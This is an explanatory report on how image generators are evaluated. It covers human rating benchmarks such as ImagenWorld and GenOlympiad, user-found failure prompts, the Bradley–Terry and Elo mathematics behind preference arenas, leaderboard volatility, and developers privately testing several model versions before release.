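Human raters can notice errors that nobody programmed a judge to look for, provided the rating form has room to report them. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed this way. Its 3,600 condition sets, each an instruction plus any accompanying pictures, cover six tasks in six domains, with 100 sets for each combination.

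In three of the tasks, the model generates a new image from text alone, from text and one reference picture, or from text and several. In the other three, it edits an existing picture, again with no reference, one or several. The domains are artworks, photorealistic images, information graphics, textual graphics (such as posters and memes), computer graphics and screenshots.

The researchers tested 14 generators, four of which could do all six tasks. People rated about 6,500 images from 1,080 of the condition sets, with three people scoring each image from 1 to 5 on following the instruction, looks, coherence and freedom from visual flaws. Anyone who gave a score below 5 had to say what was wrong.

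Two aids helped annotators mark flaws faster. A language model listed the objects that should appear, and annotators ticked any that were missing or distorted. Another program divided the picture into numbered segments, and annotators picked the ones with flaws. If neither aid covered a problem, annotators could write a description or draw a box around it. The aids may have steered annotators towards some errors, but the descriptions and boxes let them report errors that no one had expected.

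The errors included pie charts whose shares didn't add up to 100%, receipts whose totals didn't match the items, and chart legends that didn't fit the data. A test that checks only objects and colours would pass a receipt with bad arithmetic. On a scale from 0 to 1, artworks and photorealistic images averaged about 0.78, while screenshots and information graphics averaged about 0.55. Edits scored about 0.1 lower than new images. The generators were from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current ones perform.

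Two failures stood out in editing. Sometimes the generator ignored the picture it was supposed to edit and made a new one, and sometimes it returned the picture unchanged. Most generators were much more prone to one failure than the other. The table shows how often five of them made a new image, along with their human ratings for edits from text alone.

| Generator | Edits that produced an entirely new image | Rating for following the instruction (0 to 1) | Overall rating (0 to 1) |
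|---|---|---|---|
| IC-Edit | 0.6% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 3.4% | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 14.4% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| OmniGen2 | 17% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Step1X-Edit | 17% | 0.34 | 0.46 |

A generator that rarely replaces the picture it was asked to edit isn't necessarily a good editor. IC-Edit almost never replaced the picture, but it followed instructions less well than FLUX.1 Kontext, which replaced it in one edit out of seven. Someone who measured only how often the picture was replaced would choose the wrong tool.

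Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues suggest that design is part of the cause. OmniGen2 and Step1X-Edit combine a language model with a diffusion model, and the text may override the source picture. But FLUX.1 Kontext is a pure diffusion model, so this design can't be the only cause. The researchers think that training FLUX.1 Kontext on a mixture of small edits, large edits and new compositions made it less likely to preserve the original. Five generators are too few to separate these explanations.

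The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, using the same four criteria. Overall, it ranked images about as well as a person did. It put pairs of images in the same order as the average of two people about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for one person against the average of two others. It was weaker on visual flaws, where it agreed with people slightly less often than they agreed with each other, and its scores were too favorable by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

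The judge's scores also matched people's less closely for the best generator, GPT-Image-1. For images made from text alone, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.39 for GPT-Image-1 and between 0.70 and 0.81 for the other nine generators. Nearly all of GPT-Image-1's images were good, so they differed little in quality, and people also agreed with each other less about them.

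Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues conclude that judge models can rank images but can't yet replace people in locating errors. They have direct evidence for the first claim, but their only evidence for the second is that the judge was weak on visual flaws, because they asked it for scores and never had it mark an object or a segment.

### Failures that users find

Users try a wider range of prompts than any research team, and some of the failures they find have become standard tests. In one of the best known, many generators drew an ordinary serving when asked for a wine glass filled to the brim. OpenRouter's *Full wine glass* says the likely reason is that almost every photo of wine in the training data shows a glass about a third full.

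Individuals also publish collections of such prompts. Simon Willison (2025), in *GenAI Image Editing Showdown*, recommended one by Shaun Pedicini, who tried 12 editing tasks on seven models. One task was to remove all the brown sweets from a glass bowl, and only Qwen-Image-Edit succeeded.

In August 2026, OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through one service, published a page based on this idea. Thomas (2026) introduced it in *Image Benchmarks* as an alternative to sample galleries, which he called "curated eye candy", and to arena votes, which measure what people like rather than what a model can do. The page shows 39 models' results for the same prompts side by side, with the price and generation time of each image.

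The prompts belong to seven families: improbable scenes, counting, text, spatial relations, negation, editing and consistency. Most target a particular shortcut. OpenRouter's *Mirror* asks for a red cup and a green bottle in front of a bathroom mirror, because many models paste a second copy of the objects where the reflection should be. *Cards & dice* asks for the seven of hearts, eight of spades, nine of diamonds and ten of clubs in that order, so a viewer can check each card separately. *Occlusion* asks for a mug behind a book that hides the mug's left third, which catches models that place objects side by side.

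The page shows bad results as well as good ones, unlike a launch gallery, and anyone can judge them at a glance. But a single picture could come from a model with almost any success rate. Marcus's objection to Alexander's bet also applies here, since developers can train their models on a famous prompt.

### Why a search gives no failure rate

Suppose users' requests fall into types, with type i making up a share wᵢ of all requests and failing at a rate fᵢ. The overall failure rate is

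R = Σ wᵢ · fᵢ

A search looks for types with a high failure rate fᵢ. It doesn't measure how often people ask for those types or the failure rate on everything else. The 97% failure rate for a cat fighting a fish is real for that prompt, but if one request in 100,000 resembled it, fixing the problem would lower the overall failure rate by less than 0.001 percentage points.

By the classifiers' count, the noise search found a failure on Stable Diffusion 2.1 every time. But when Liu and colleagues used ordinary random noise to generate images of five objects that the search had shown to be fragile, only 2.7% of the images were wrong.

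The 56% in the *Failure Atlas* table isn't the failure rate users would see either. It gives a dusty chopstick the same weight as a red car, and it depends on which combinations the program skipped or tested first. Some regions are also listed by chance. If a generator draws an object correctly 85% of the time, its score on 25 images will fall below 80% about one time in six. Measuring how bad a region is therefore requires new images, because the ones that put it on the list are likely to exaggerate the problem.

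The prompts in *ImagenWorld* weren't chosen because models had failed on them, so its results give failure rates. FLUX.1 Kontext made a new image instead of editing the one it was given in 14.4% of edits. That rate applies to the benchmark's mix of edits, and ordinary users may ask for a different mix.

To estimate how often a newly found failure will occur in practice, testers need to measure how often the situation that triggers it comes up and how often the generator fails in that situation. Suppose a search shows that a generator often drops accents from names, and the print shop that tested its old orders wants to know how many of its posters this would affect. It finds accented names in 6% of last year's orders, picks some of those orders at random and generates new posters for them. If 40% of these posters lose an accent, the fault would spoil about 2.4% of all the shop's posters (40%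 of 6%).

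## What do human preference votes measure?

In a preference vote, a person chooses between two images made for the same prompt. These votes rank generators but don't measure how often each one fails. They produce the most widely quoted rankings, and developers use them to train models and to choose which version to release.

### Pairs, grades and checklists

In a side-by-side study, raters see two generators' images for the same prompt and choose one. In a graded study, they see one image and score it, usually from 1 to 5. In a checklist study, they answer a yes-or-no question about each detail the prompt asks for, or mark the words of the prompt that the image gets wrong.

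Google evaluated both of the image generators it announced in 2022 by having people choose between images side by side. The Imagen team wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts, and the Parti team wrote PartiPrompts, a set of about 1,600. The table compares these sets with later ones, using counts from *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

| Prompt set | What raters did | Prompts | Judgements per image | Total judgements |
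|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | Chose between two images | 200 | 25 | 25,000 |
| PartiPrompts | Chose between two images | 1,600 | 5 | 16,000 |
| TIFA160 | Graded one image | 160 | 2 | 1,600 |
| HEIM | Graded one image | 708 | about 5 | about 150,000 |
| DSG1K | Answered a checklist | 1,060 | 3 | 9,600 |
| Gecko | All of these | 2,000 | about 13.5 | about 108,000 |

Few other projects were nearly as large or described their work as fully. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on image generators from 2017 to 2022. Seventeen had no human study. Of the 20 that did, 18 gave the number of samples, 11 the number of raters and four the number of ratings per sample. Five included the raters' instructions, and none reported how well the raters agreed. Many tested fewer than 100 samples per generator.

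The wording of questions and labels can change how much raters agree. Otani and colleagues had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, grade 200 pictures, half of them real photographs and half generated by Stable Diffusion. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows for more than two raters and for graded scales. When the five grades had the usual vague labels, alpha was 0.18 for realism and 0.07 for prompt alignment, so raters agreed little more than they would by chance. More specific questions and labels raised alpha to 0.39 and 0.26.

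The choice of raters mattered even more. One group only had to be adults with a long record of approved work, and they spent about 12 seconds on each task. They rated Stable Diffusion's images 3.81 out of 5 for realism and real photographs 4.78. Another group had "Master" status, which Amazon gives to workers with a good record. They spent about 25 seconds and rated the generated images 2.65 and the photographs 4.58. The gap was 0.97 points for the first group and 1.93 for the second, so hiring less careful raters could have halved the generator's apparent shortfall.

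In their main study, Otani and colleagues collected three grades for each of 5,000 images, made up of four generators' outputs and real photographs for the same 1,000 captions. The grading took 30 hours and cost about $750 before the platform's fees. They then drew smaller samples from the results to see when the ranking became stable. They say in one place that this takes more than 100 prompts and in another more than 500. With few raters per image, Stable Diffusion sometimes ranked above real photographs at matching the caption.

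The researchers proposed that future studies use their questions and labels, and they published their code, their ratings and a template for reporting the details that other papers had left out. They preferred grades to side-by-side choices because an image can win a comparison just because the other image is bad, and because results against one year's rivals can't be compared with results against the next year's. But raters can also disagree about grades. On DrawBench's difficult prompts, alpha, which measures agreement between raters, fell to 0.13 for realism and 0.19 for prompt alignment, even with the better questions and raters.

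### The same four generators, judged four ways

Wiles and colleagues at Google tested how much the judging format matters. People judged four generators on the same 2,000 prompts in four ways: grades, a mark for each word, a yes-or-no checklist and side-by-side choices. Half the prompts came from existing collections. A language model wrote the other half to cover 12 skills, such as counting and lettering, and the researchers checked its prompts. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 1, for the three formats in which people judged one image at a time.

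| Generator | Existing prompts: grades | Words | Checklist | Skill prompts: grades | Words | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Stable Diffusion XL had the highest average on the existing prompts, and Muse, one of Google's own models, had the highest on the skill prompts. On the existing prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was a close second when scored by grades or by words, but last when scored by checklist. The developer of each of these four models could have found a fair-sounding test that made its model look better than at least one rival.

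Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. Wiles and colleagues repeated the comparison with a significance test and found that Stable Diffusion XL and Muse were about equally good on the existing prompts. They concluded that Muse was the best of the four overall.

In the Gecko study, raters agreed with each other less when choosing between two images than when marking words or answering a checklist. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was below 0.5 for six of the 12 side-by-side comparisons, but ranged from 0.57 to 0.82 for words and checklists. When both images are right or both are wrong, the choice depends on taste, which may explain the lower agreement. Otani and colleagues had expected side-by-side ratings to be more consistent than grades, because choosing between two images is easier. Ratings from the three formats that judge one image at a time predicted the side-by-side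 winner only about 70% of the time.

Some prompts are hard to judge in any format. One asked for a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that many raters won't recognise, and another for "a futuristic sculpture". Wiles and colleagues picked out 1,256 prompts on which raters agreed well. On the skill prompts among these, all four formats ranked the generators in the same order. But this filter may remove some of the more interesting prompts.

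The format can also change which automatic judge looks best. For the existing prompts, TIFA matched people's grades better than PyramidCLIP, a relative of CLIP (correlations of 0.34 and 0.27). But PyramidCLIP picked the winner of a side-by-side comparison 64% of the time, and TIFA only 42%. One likely reason is that two images often get the same number of TIFA's questions right, so it can't choose between them. A judge called Gecko did well in every format, though Wiles and colleagues designed both Gecko and the test.

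### How votes become an Elo score

Public rankings have to combine votes on many pairs of generators, and they usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every generator a strength s, and the chance that people prefer A's image to B's is

s_A / (s_A + s_B)

To find the strengths, a program starts with a guess and repeatedly updates each one:

new s_A = (A's wins) / Σ n_AB / (s_A + s_B)

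Here n_AB is the number of votes between A and B, and the sum runs over all of A's opponents. Suppose A and B are the only generators, and A wins 60 of 100 votes. Starting from s = 1 for both, the first update gives 60/50 = 1.2 for A and 40/50 = 0.8 for B, and further updates change nothing. DesignArena's *Methodology* defines the rating as 400 · log₁₀(s), which is 31.7 for A and −38.8 for B, a gap of about 70 points. Rating sites usually add a constant to every score so that none is negative.

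For any two generators, the gap depends only on the win rate P:

gap = 400 · log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

The model can also predict results for pairs of generators that voters have never compared. If A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, then A should beat C about 69% of the time. This assumes that each generator has a single strength across all prompts. If C is much better than A at lettering and much worse at faces, 69% could be badly wrong for both kinds of prompt.

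To see why the gap gives no failure rate, suppose that voters always prefer a correct image to a wrong one and toss a coin when both are correct or both are wrong. If A is correct with probability a and B with probability b, A wins with probability

a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

If generator A has a 60% win rate against generator B, A is right 20 percentage points more often than B, whether both are usually right or usually wrong.

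| A's failure rate | B's failure rate | A's win rate | Elo gap | Pairs with both images wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% | 70 | 0% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 70 | 24% |
| 80% | 100% | 60% | 70 | 80% |

The first row compares a flawless generator with a decent one, and the last compares a poor generator with one that never succeeds. A reader who sees only the ratings can't tell these two cases apart. Two generators that never make a mistake could also be 70 points apart, if 60% of people prefer the first one's style.

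Given the last column, a simple improvement would be to let voters choose "both bad" as well as A, B or a tie, as they can on a small voting site described in BudgetPixel's *Arena prompts and methodology*. If people chose "both bad" whenever neither image matched the prompt, the share of those votes would distinguish the three rows.

### Who votes, and on what

*GenAI Arena* (2024) describes its platform as the first open one to rank image generators and similar models by users' preferences. The larger arenas today work quite differently.

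| | Arena | Artificial Analysis | Design Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Anyone who visits the site | Evaluators the company has screened | Anyone who visits the site |
| Who writes the prompts | The voter | The company, with new ones every month | The voter |
| What the voter sees | Two images | Two images | Four models' results, in five pairs |
| Votes per model | At least 1,000 before it joins the ranking | About 1,900 to 21,500 in September 2026 | Preliminary until it has about 200 |
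| Margin of error | Published | Published, ±7 to ±13 points | None described |

Near a win rate of 50%, one percentage point equals about seven Elo points. If all votes are independent, the margin of error is about ±48 points with 200 votes, ±22 with 1,000 and ±6 with 13,000. A model with a few hundred votes on Design Arena could therefore be ranked far from its true place. Design Arena's votes also aren't independent, because a session's five votes all compare four results from one prompt. Each result appears in two or three of the pairs, so one unlucky result can lose several votes.

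Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the Image Arena ranking that OpenAI cited when it launched gpt-image-2. Voters choose their own prompts, so the ranking reflects their interests. Arena analysed more than 4 million prompts and found that about 43% were for photorealistic or cinematic images and about 10% were for 3D work. The order changes with the kind of prompt. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits, and Nano Banana Pro ranked above GPT-Image-1.5, the overall leader, for 3D work.

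About 15% of Arena's prompts were unsuitable, including requests for a CV in plain text or for a video. Once Arena removed them, the best models' scores rose and the weakest models' scores fell, as we would expect if votes on such prompts are close to random. If 15% of votes were random, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 58.5%, and the gap between the two models' scores would shrink from 70 points to 60.

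Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, opened its image ranking to the public in 2024, and the first version used about 45,000 votes. It now uses screened evaluators, who must look at both images for a minimum time and get short hints about what to check. According to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company makes one image per prompt with seed 42 and each model's default settings, so nobody picks among several images. It spreads the prompts evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and film, and nine abilities, such as lettering and human anatomy. A difficult ability therefore counts as much as a common one, whereas on Arena an ability's weight depends on how often people ask for it.

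Every month, Artificial Analysis drops prompts on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. This makes sense for a ranking, because such prompts don't help separate the models. But a prompt that every generator gets wrong will often be one of them, so the rule tends to remove evidence of failures that all generators share, which someone measuring failure rates would most want to keep.

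Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rates every model against FLUX.2 [dev], whose score is fixed at 1000. In the September 2026 edition, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst scored 1195 and Flare 1189, each with a margin of 9 points. The six-point gap means that people would prefer Sunburst's image to Flare's 51% of the time. GPT Image 2 scored 1171, so voters would choose it over Sunburst about 47% of the time. Sunburst's lead over GPT Image 2 is therefore small for a single picture made from text, though OpenAI called the newer model more reliable.

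The company warns that its margins of error may be too narrow because they are calculated as if every vote were independent. The print shop had the same problem with its four posters per order. If thousands of people judge one image for each of a few hundred prompts, extra votes give a very precise measure of those images but little information about what the generator would do with other prompts or seeds.

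A score also depends on the version of the ranking. The table compares the September scores with those from June.

| Generator | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 1339 | 1171 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1265 | 1105 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | 1265 | 1020 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic) | 1230 | 993 |

GPT Image 2's score fell by 168 points in three months, but the model itself didn't get that much worse. An equal drop in every score would only have changed the scale. However, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 went from level with GPT Image 1.5 to 85 points behind it, which lowered its expected win rate against that model from 50% to 38%. The switch to screened evaluators and new prompts seems the most likely reason, since Artificial Analysis described its ranking in June as based on users' votes. HiDream had more than 13,000 votes in September, so chance can't explain a drop of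 this size.

Different arenas can disagree about the size of a model's lead. When gpt-image-2 launched, its lead on Arena implied a win rate of about 80% against its nearest rival. In June, its 74-point lead over GPT Image 1.5 on Artificial Analysis' ranking implied a win rate of only about 60%. Both figures may be right for the people who voted and the prompts they judged.

A generator's score also depends on its settings. Artificial Analysis lists P-Image-Ideogram at five quality levels, with scores ranging from 916 at the lowest level to 997 at the second highest. OpenAI's two leading entries use the "max" setting, which costs about $211 per 1,000 images. A customer who pays for a cheaper setting will probably get images that voters like less.

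### Models that learn from votes

Votes are slow to collect, so researchers train models to predict them. The best known for images are ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS (Human Preference Score) series. They learned from different people: trained annotators for ImageReward, users of a web app for PickScore and, for the first HPS, members of an online community who made pictures with Stable Diffusion. Each model reads a prompt and an image and gives a number r. The predicted chance that people prefer image A to image B is

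e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a strength for each image instead of each generator. Training adjusts the model to make people's choices as probable as possible. A difference of 0.41 in r corresponds to a 60% chance that people prefer the image with the higher r, whether the two values are high or low, so r, like an Elo score, can't serve as a pass mark.

Such a model can only learn what voters noticed. If most of them didn't notice that an image had nine apples when the prompt asked for ten, the model will learn that a missing apple hardly matters. Its predictions are also reliable only for images like the ones people voted on. This causes little trouble when it scores ordinary outputs, but training a generator to raise r pushes the generator towards whatever images score highest, including kinds that no voter saw.

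Training an image generator to raise a score can make its images worse. Hong and colleagues got garish colours by training on HPS, and *Pref-GRPO* reports a collapse while the preference score kept rising. An older case involved CLIP, which learned from captions instead of votes. LAFITE, one of the four generators in the study by Otani and colleagues, was trained with guidance from CLIP. It got a CLIPScore of 0.82, higher than the 0.76 of real photographs, but people gave its images 1.77 out of 5 for realism, the lowest score of the four generators. They gave its images 3.73 for prompt alignment, compared with 4.78 for the photographs.

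Developers can also learn from the people who will rank their models. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters that the site shares some of their feedback with model developers. In 2024, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* let companies testing unreleased models see up to 20% of the votes. This feedback probably helps developers make images that people like. But a generator that has learned the tastes of Arena's voters will have an advantage on Arena that it may not have with a company's designers.

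### Picking the best of several models

A developer can pick among models just as it can among images. It makes several versions, has people vote on all of them and releases the one with the highest score. This is more honest than showing the best image from a batch, because users get the version that was tested. But the winner's score will be partly luck, and the public won't see the other versions' scores.

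We can use the best-of-N calculation to estimate how much luck raises the top score. With 1,000 votes per version, a score has a margin of about ±22 points, or a standard deviation of 11. If a developer tested three equally good versions, the best would score about 9 points above their true rating on average. With 27 versions, it would score about 22 points above, enough to overtake a close rival.

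*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the Arena ranking for language models, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and that some companies could choose to publish only their best result. The researchers acknowledged that the organisers had taken on a lot of work and that the problems may have built up gradually. According to a summary by Cohere, they recommended that every submission be final, that developers disclose all their attempts, and that the site limit the number of private versions.

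LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies that the organisers favoured large companies. It says that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they made more. It also rejects the claim that the same model could get substantially different scores when submitted twice. In the example at issue, the scores were 1069 and 1054, a 15-point difference that was smaller than the margin of error on either score.

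This answers the claim that the scores were inconsistent, but not the one about picking. A developer with many attempts can take advantage of random differences of 15 points. If only a few companies can afford to build 27 versions, they have an advantage even when the rules are the same for everyone.

Arena's current rules deal with part of the problem. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several unreleased versions under code names, see the results privately, and withdraw versions. But if a company releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. A version that got a high score by chance will probably not get it again. Once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, the developer can't stop the test.

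The new votes don't remove the lead a company gains by choosing the best of several versions that really differ. If three versions have true ratings that vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, the best will be about 25 points above the average one, and it will keep that lead. The result is fair for Arena's voters, who did prefer that version, but it may be a poor guide for people with other needs, because the company never learned which version made the fewest spelling mistakes.

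All of the evidence about *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s 27 versions concerns language models. The rules for unreleased models are the same for images, and there are several reports of OpenAI using them:

- In December 2025, users reported two unknown image models, "Chestnut" and "Hazelnut", on both Arena and Design Arena, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI is Reportedly Working on New AI Image Models*. OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 that month.
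- In April 2026, TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests next-gen Image V2 model on ChatGPT and LM Arena* (2026) listed three versions, called "packingtape", "maskingtape" and "gaffertape", that had appeared on Arena and disappeared within days. ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed later in the month.
- In August 2026, a model called "mona-lisa-1" appeared on Arena. ETtoday's *OpenAI神秘模型現身Arena 代號「蒙娜麗莎」疑似GPT Image 2.5新版本* (2026) reported that some of its images had an invisible watermark that linked them to OpenAI, though this didn't prove which model it was.
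- In October 2026, "aurora-red-alpha", "aurora-green-alpha" and "aurora-blue-alpha" appeared briefly in OpenAI's list of models for developers, and image models with the same names then turned up on Arena.

The October case has the best evidence because the names were in OpenAI's own list. OpenAI had not said what the models were, according to 智东西's *GPT-Image-3要来了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report. One tester quoted there found the red version faster and the green one slower but better, but gave no times or full record of his tests. Testers quoted in 量子位's *OpenAI三款新模型被扒，Fable 5.5都快来了，憋半天就这？* thought blue was the strongest, then green, then red. They posted a handful of pictures, including a tabby cat and a pelican carrying a bicycle, so they were also judging from picked examples.

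These reports make it very likely that OpenAI tests several versions of its image models on Arena before a launch. They don't show that it used the scores to choose which one to release. The three Aurora models may have been a fast, a medium and a slow version that OpenAI meant to offer together, as it did in September with Flare and Sunburst. Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November, may or may not have been one of them. If OpenAI kept the best and dropped the others, only OpenAI and Arena would know how much their scores differed.

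## Where do the strongest image generators still fail, and how often?

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the Google generator better known as Nano Banana, had very different success rates on three tests. People accepted 93.1% of its images for GenEval's prompts and 31.0% for GenEval 2's. On *GenOlympiad*, by Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), it succeeded on 5.5% of prompts. In all three tests an image had to meet every requirement, so most of the difference comes from what the prompts asked for. Newer generators' failure rates also depend on the request, ranging from about 1% to about 90%.

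### 801 prompts chosen to be hard

Hu and colleagues published GenOlympiad in October 2026 to find out where the strongest generators fail. Its 801 prompts test nine abilities. One prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for 12 lines of rhyme that all end in "-ation". Others ask for a comic whose character wears the same hat and rings in every panel, or a chemical structure drawn from its code. The median prompt is 169 words long.

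A program marks each image. For the dice prompt, it works in three steps:

1. The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice. If any answer is no, the image scores zero.
2. The program draws a box around each die, and Gemini checks whether the boxes are in the right places. If they aren't, the program tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
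3. The program lists the boxes and the number on each die, and ordinary code counts the dice and adds up the numbers.

For a prompt about a compass needle pointing at the setting sun, a program extends the line of the needle, outlines the sun, and checks whether the two meet. The strict score is the percentage of images that pass every hard question, with an average of 2.2 hard questions per prompt. The relaxed score gives partial credit.

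Drawing boxes and lines as evidence makes the grading much more reliable. Hu and colleagues recruited 41 people to answer the same questions as the program. On 117 hard questions that needed drawn evidence, Gemini agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it only looked at the picture and 91.5% of the time when it used the boxes and lines.

The table gives strict scores for two of the best image generators, one of which was also tested with rewritten prompts, and for a language model that draws by writing code.

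| Ability | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text under strict rules | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Working out something the prompt doesn't state | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Scenes that contradict common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Symbols, such as circuits and sheet music | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 45.5 |
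| Consistency between distant parts of the image | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| Large counts and exact measurements | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Physical consistency | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| World knowledge | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| **All prompts, strict** | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |
| **All prompts, relaxed** | 40.0 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 56.1 |

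Nano Banana Pro did best of the image generators but still failed about three in four of the roughly 800 prompts. It passed 23.9%, with a margin of error of about three points. GPT-Image-2.5 passed 14.9%, about the same as ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro at 15.1%. The scores for single abilities are less certain. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time, its overall score fell only to 14.2%, but its score for symbols fell from 20.5% to 13.5%.

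Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score. The largest gain, from 6.5 to 55.8, was on prompts where the generator has to work something out before drawing. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131 and put them in the prompt, so the generator only has to draw them. This suggests that most of those failures came from arithmetic or planning, not drawing. Rewriting didn't help with spatial reasoning, where the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. The gain also depends on the rewriter. PromptEnhancer, a smaller model built for the job, left the overall score at 15.1.

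GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any image generator when Hu and colleagues had them write a web page that draws the picture. Code makes counting easy, since a loop that draws a die 23 times produces 23 dice. The language models also had internet access, which must have helped with prompts about current facts, such as today's air quality. But their pictures are less attractive. GPT-4.1 rated Astra's 4.61 out of 10 for looks, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5 and 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro. Even Astra failed on about three quarters of the prompts about physics and space.

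### What the 23.9 measures

The prompts were chosen to be hard. Claude Opus 5 produced about 1,600 ideas, and Hu and colleagues tried them on five generators: GPT-Image-2, GPT-Image-1.5, Nano Banana 2, FLUX.2 pro and Seedream 4.5. They kept a prompt if the five averaged below 35 points on it, or below 60 with at least one zero, and if no more than two of them got full marks. So 23.9 is a success rate on prompts where other strong generators had already scored poorly, and Hu and colleagues say the scores don't describe performance on easy prompts.

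The filter probably also affected the ranking. The top three image generators, Nano Banana Pro, Seedream 5.0 Pro and GPT-Image-2.5, were not among the five used for filtering. The researchers made new images after choosing the prompts, so unlucky images from the first round don't affect the scores, but the prompts still target the weaknesses of those five. Each example they wrote to guide Claude also showed a typical failure of GPT-Image-2. The choice of prompts may therefore explain some of the rise from 10.2 for GPT-Image-2 to 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5.

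The program drops an image if it can't locate the evidence in it, for example when objects overlap or the lettering is unreadable. Some dropped images are fine, but many are probably bad. If it had dropped a tenth of Nano Banana Pro's images, that generator's true strict score could be anywhere from 21.5 to 31.5. The program dropped more images from weaker generators, with a correlation of −0.92 between drop rate and strict score, so dropping images probably inflates their scores the most.

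The judge's mistakes, by contrast, lower the measured pass rate. Of 187 answers that people marked correct, the program marked 13 wrong, and of 178 that people marked wrong, it marked only 4 correct. If the mistakes are independent, an image that meets every requirement and faces two easy and two hard questions will pass all four only (174/187)⁴ ≈ 75% of the time. Allowing for this, people might accept about 30% of Nano Banana Pro's images.

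A few of the prompts may be faulty too. One of the researchers' examples asks for a footballer in an offside position, "behind or level with the second-to-last defender", but a player level with that defender is onside. The researchers checked the finished prompts and marking programs with spot checks and other AI models, which could easily have missed such errors.

Relaxed scores on GenOlympiad correlate strongly with ratings on three voting sites, although the benchmark wasn't designed to predict votes. But the comparison includes both small open models and the latest commercial ones, and almost any sensible test would rank the commercial ones higher. The correlation is weaker evidence about the order of the top models. Nano Banana Pro clearly leads GenOlympiad but is only in the middle of all three voting rankings. Few of the requests behind those votes depend on details like the sum of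 23 dice. Voters also consider looks, on which GPT-Image-2.5 was rated higher than Nano Banana Pro.

### Hard descriptions of real photographs

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, also looked for difficult prompts, but among descriptions that people had written of real photographs. In August 2026 they started with about 7,000 of these descriptions, had a language model rate how hard each would be to draw, and kept 48 with the highest rating. Four generators each made one image per description.

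GPT-5.4-Pro then looked at each image and wrote a list of requirements and possible faults, each with a weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview marked the image against the list and gave every failure one of 11 codes. The score is

max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points possible) × 100

One prompt described a mailbox shaped like a car. FLUX.2 drew an ordinary mailbox with wheels underneath, which anyone who wanted a car-shaped mailbox would count as a failure. The picture lost the 10 points for the shape but earned the other 44 of 54. Penalties for other faults took off 17, which gave (44 − 17)/54, or 50 out of 100.

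The table gives the average scores and the most common failures across the 48 images from each generator.

| Generator | Score | Requests it got wrong | Faults it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 84.8 | Wrong count (9), wrong position (7) | Garbled text (16), distorted shapes (12), invented objects (9) |
| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | Wrong count (8), missing element (4) | Garbled text (19), distorted shapes (16), impossible physics (7) |
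| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | Missing element (24), garbled text (12) | Garbled text (27), distorted shapes (24), invented objects (12) |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | Garbled text (20), wrong count (12) | Garbled text (29), distorted shapes (27), invented objects (15) |

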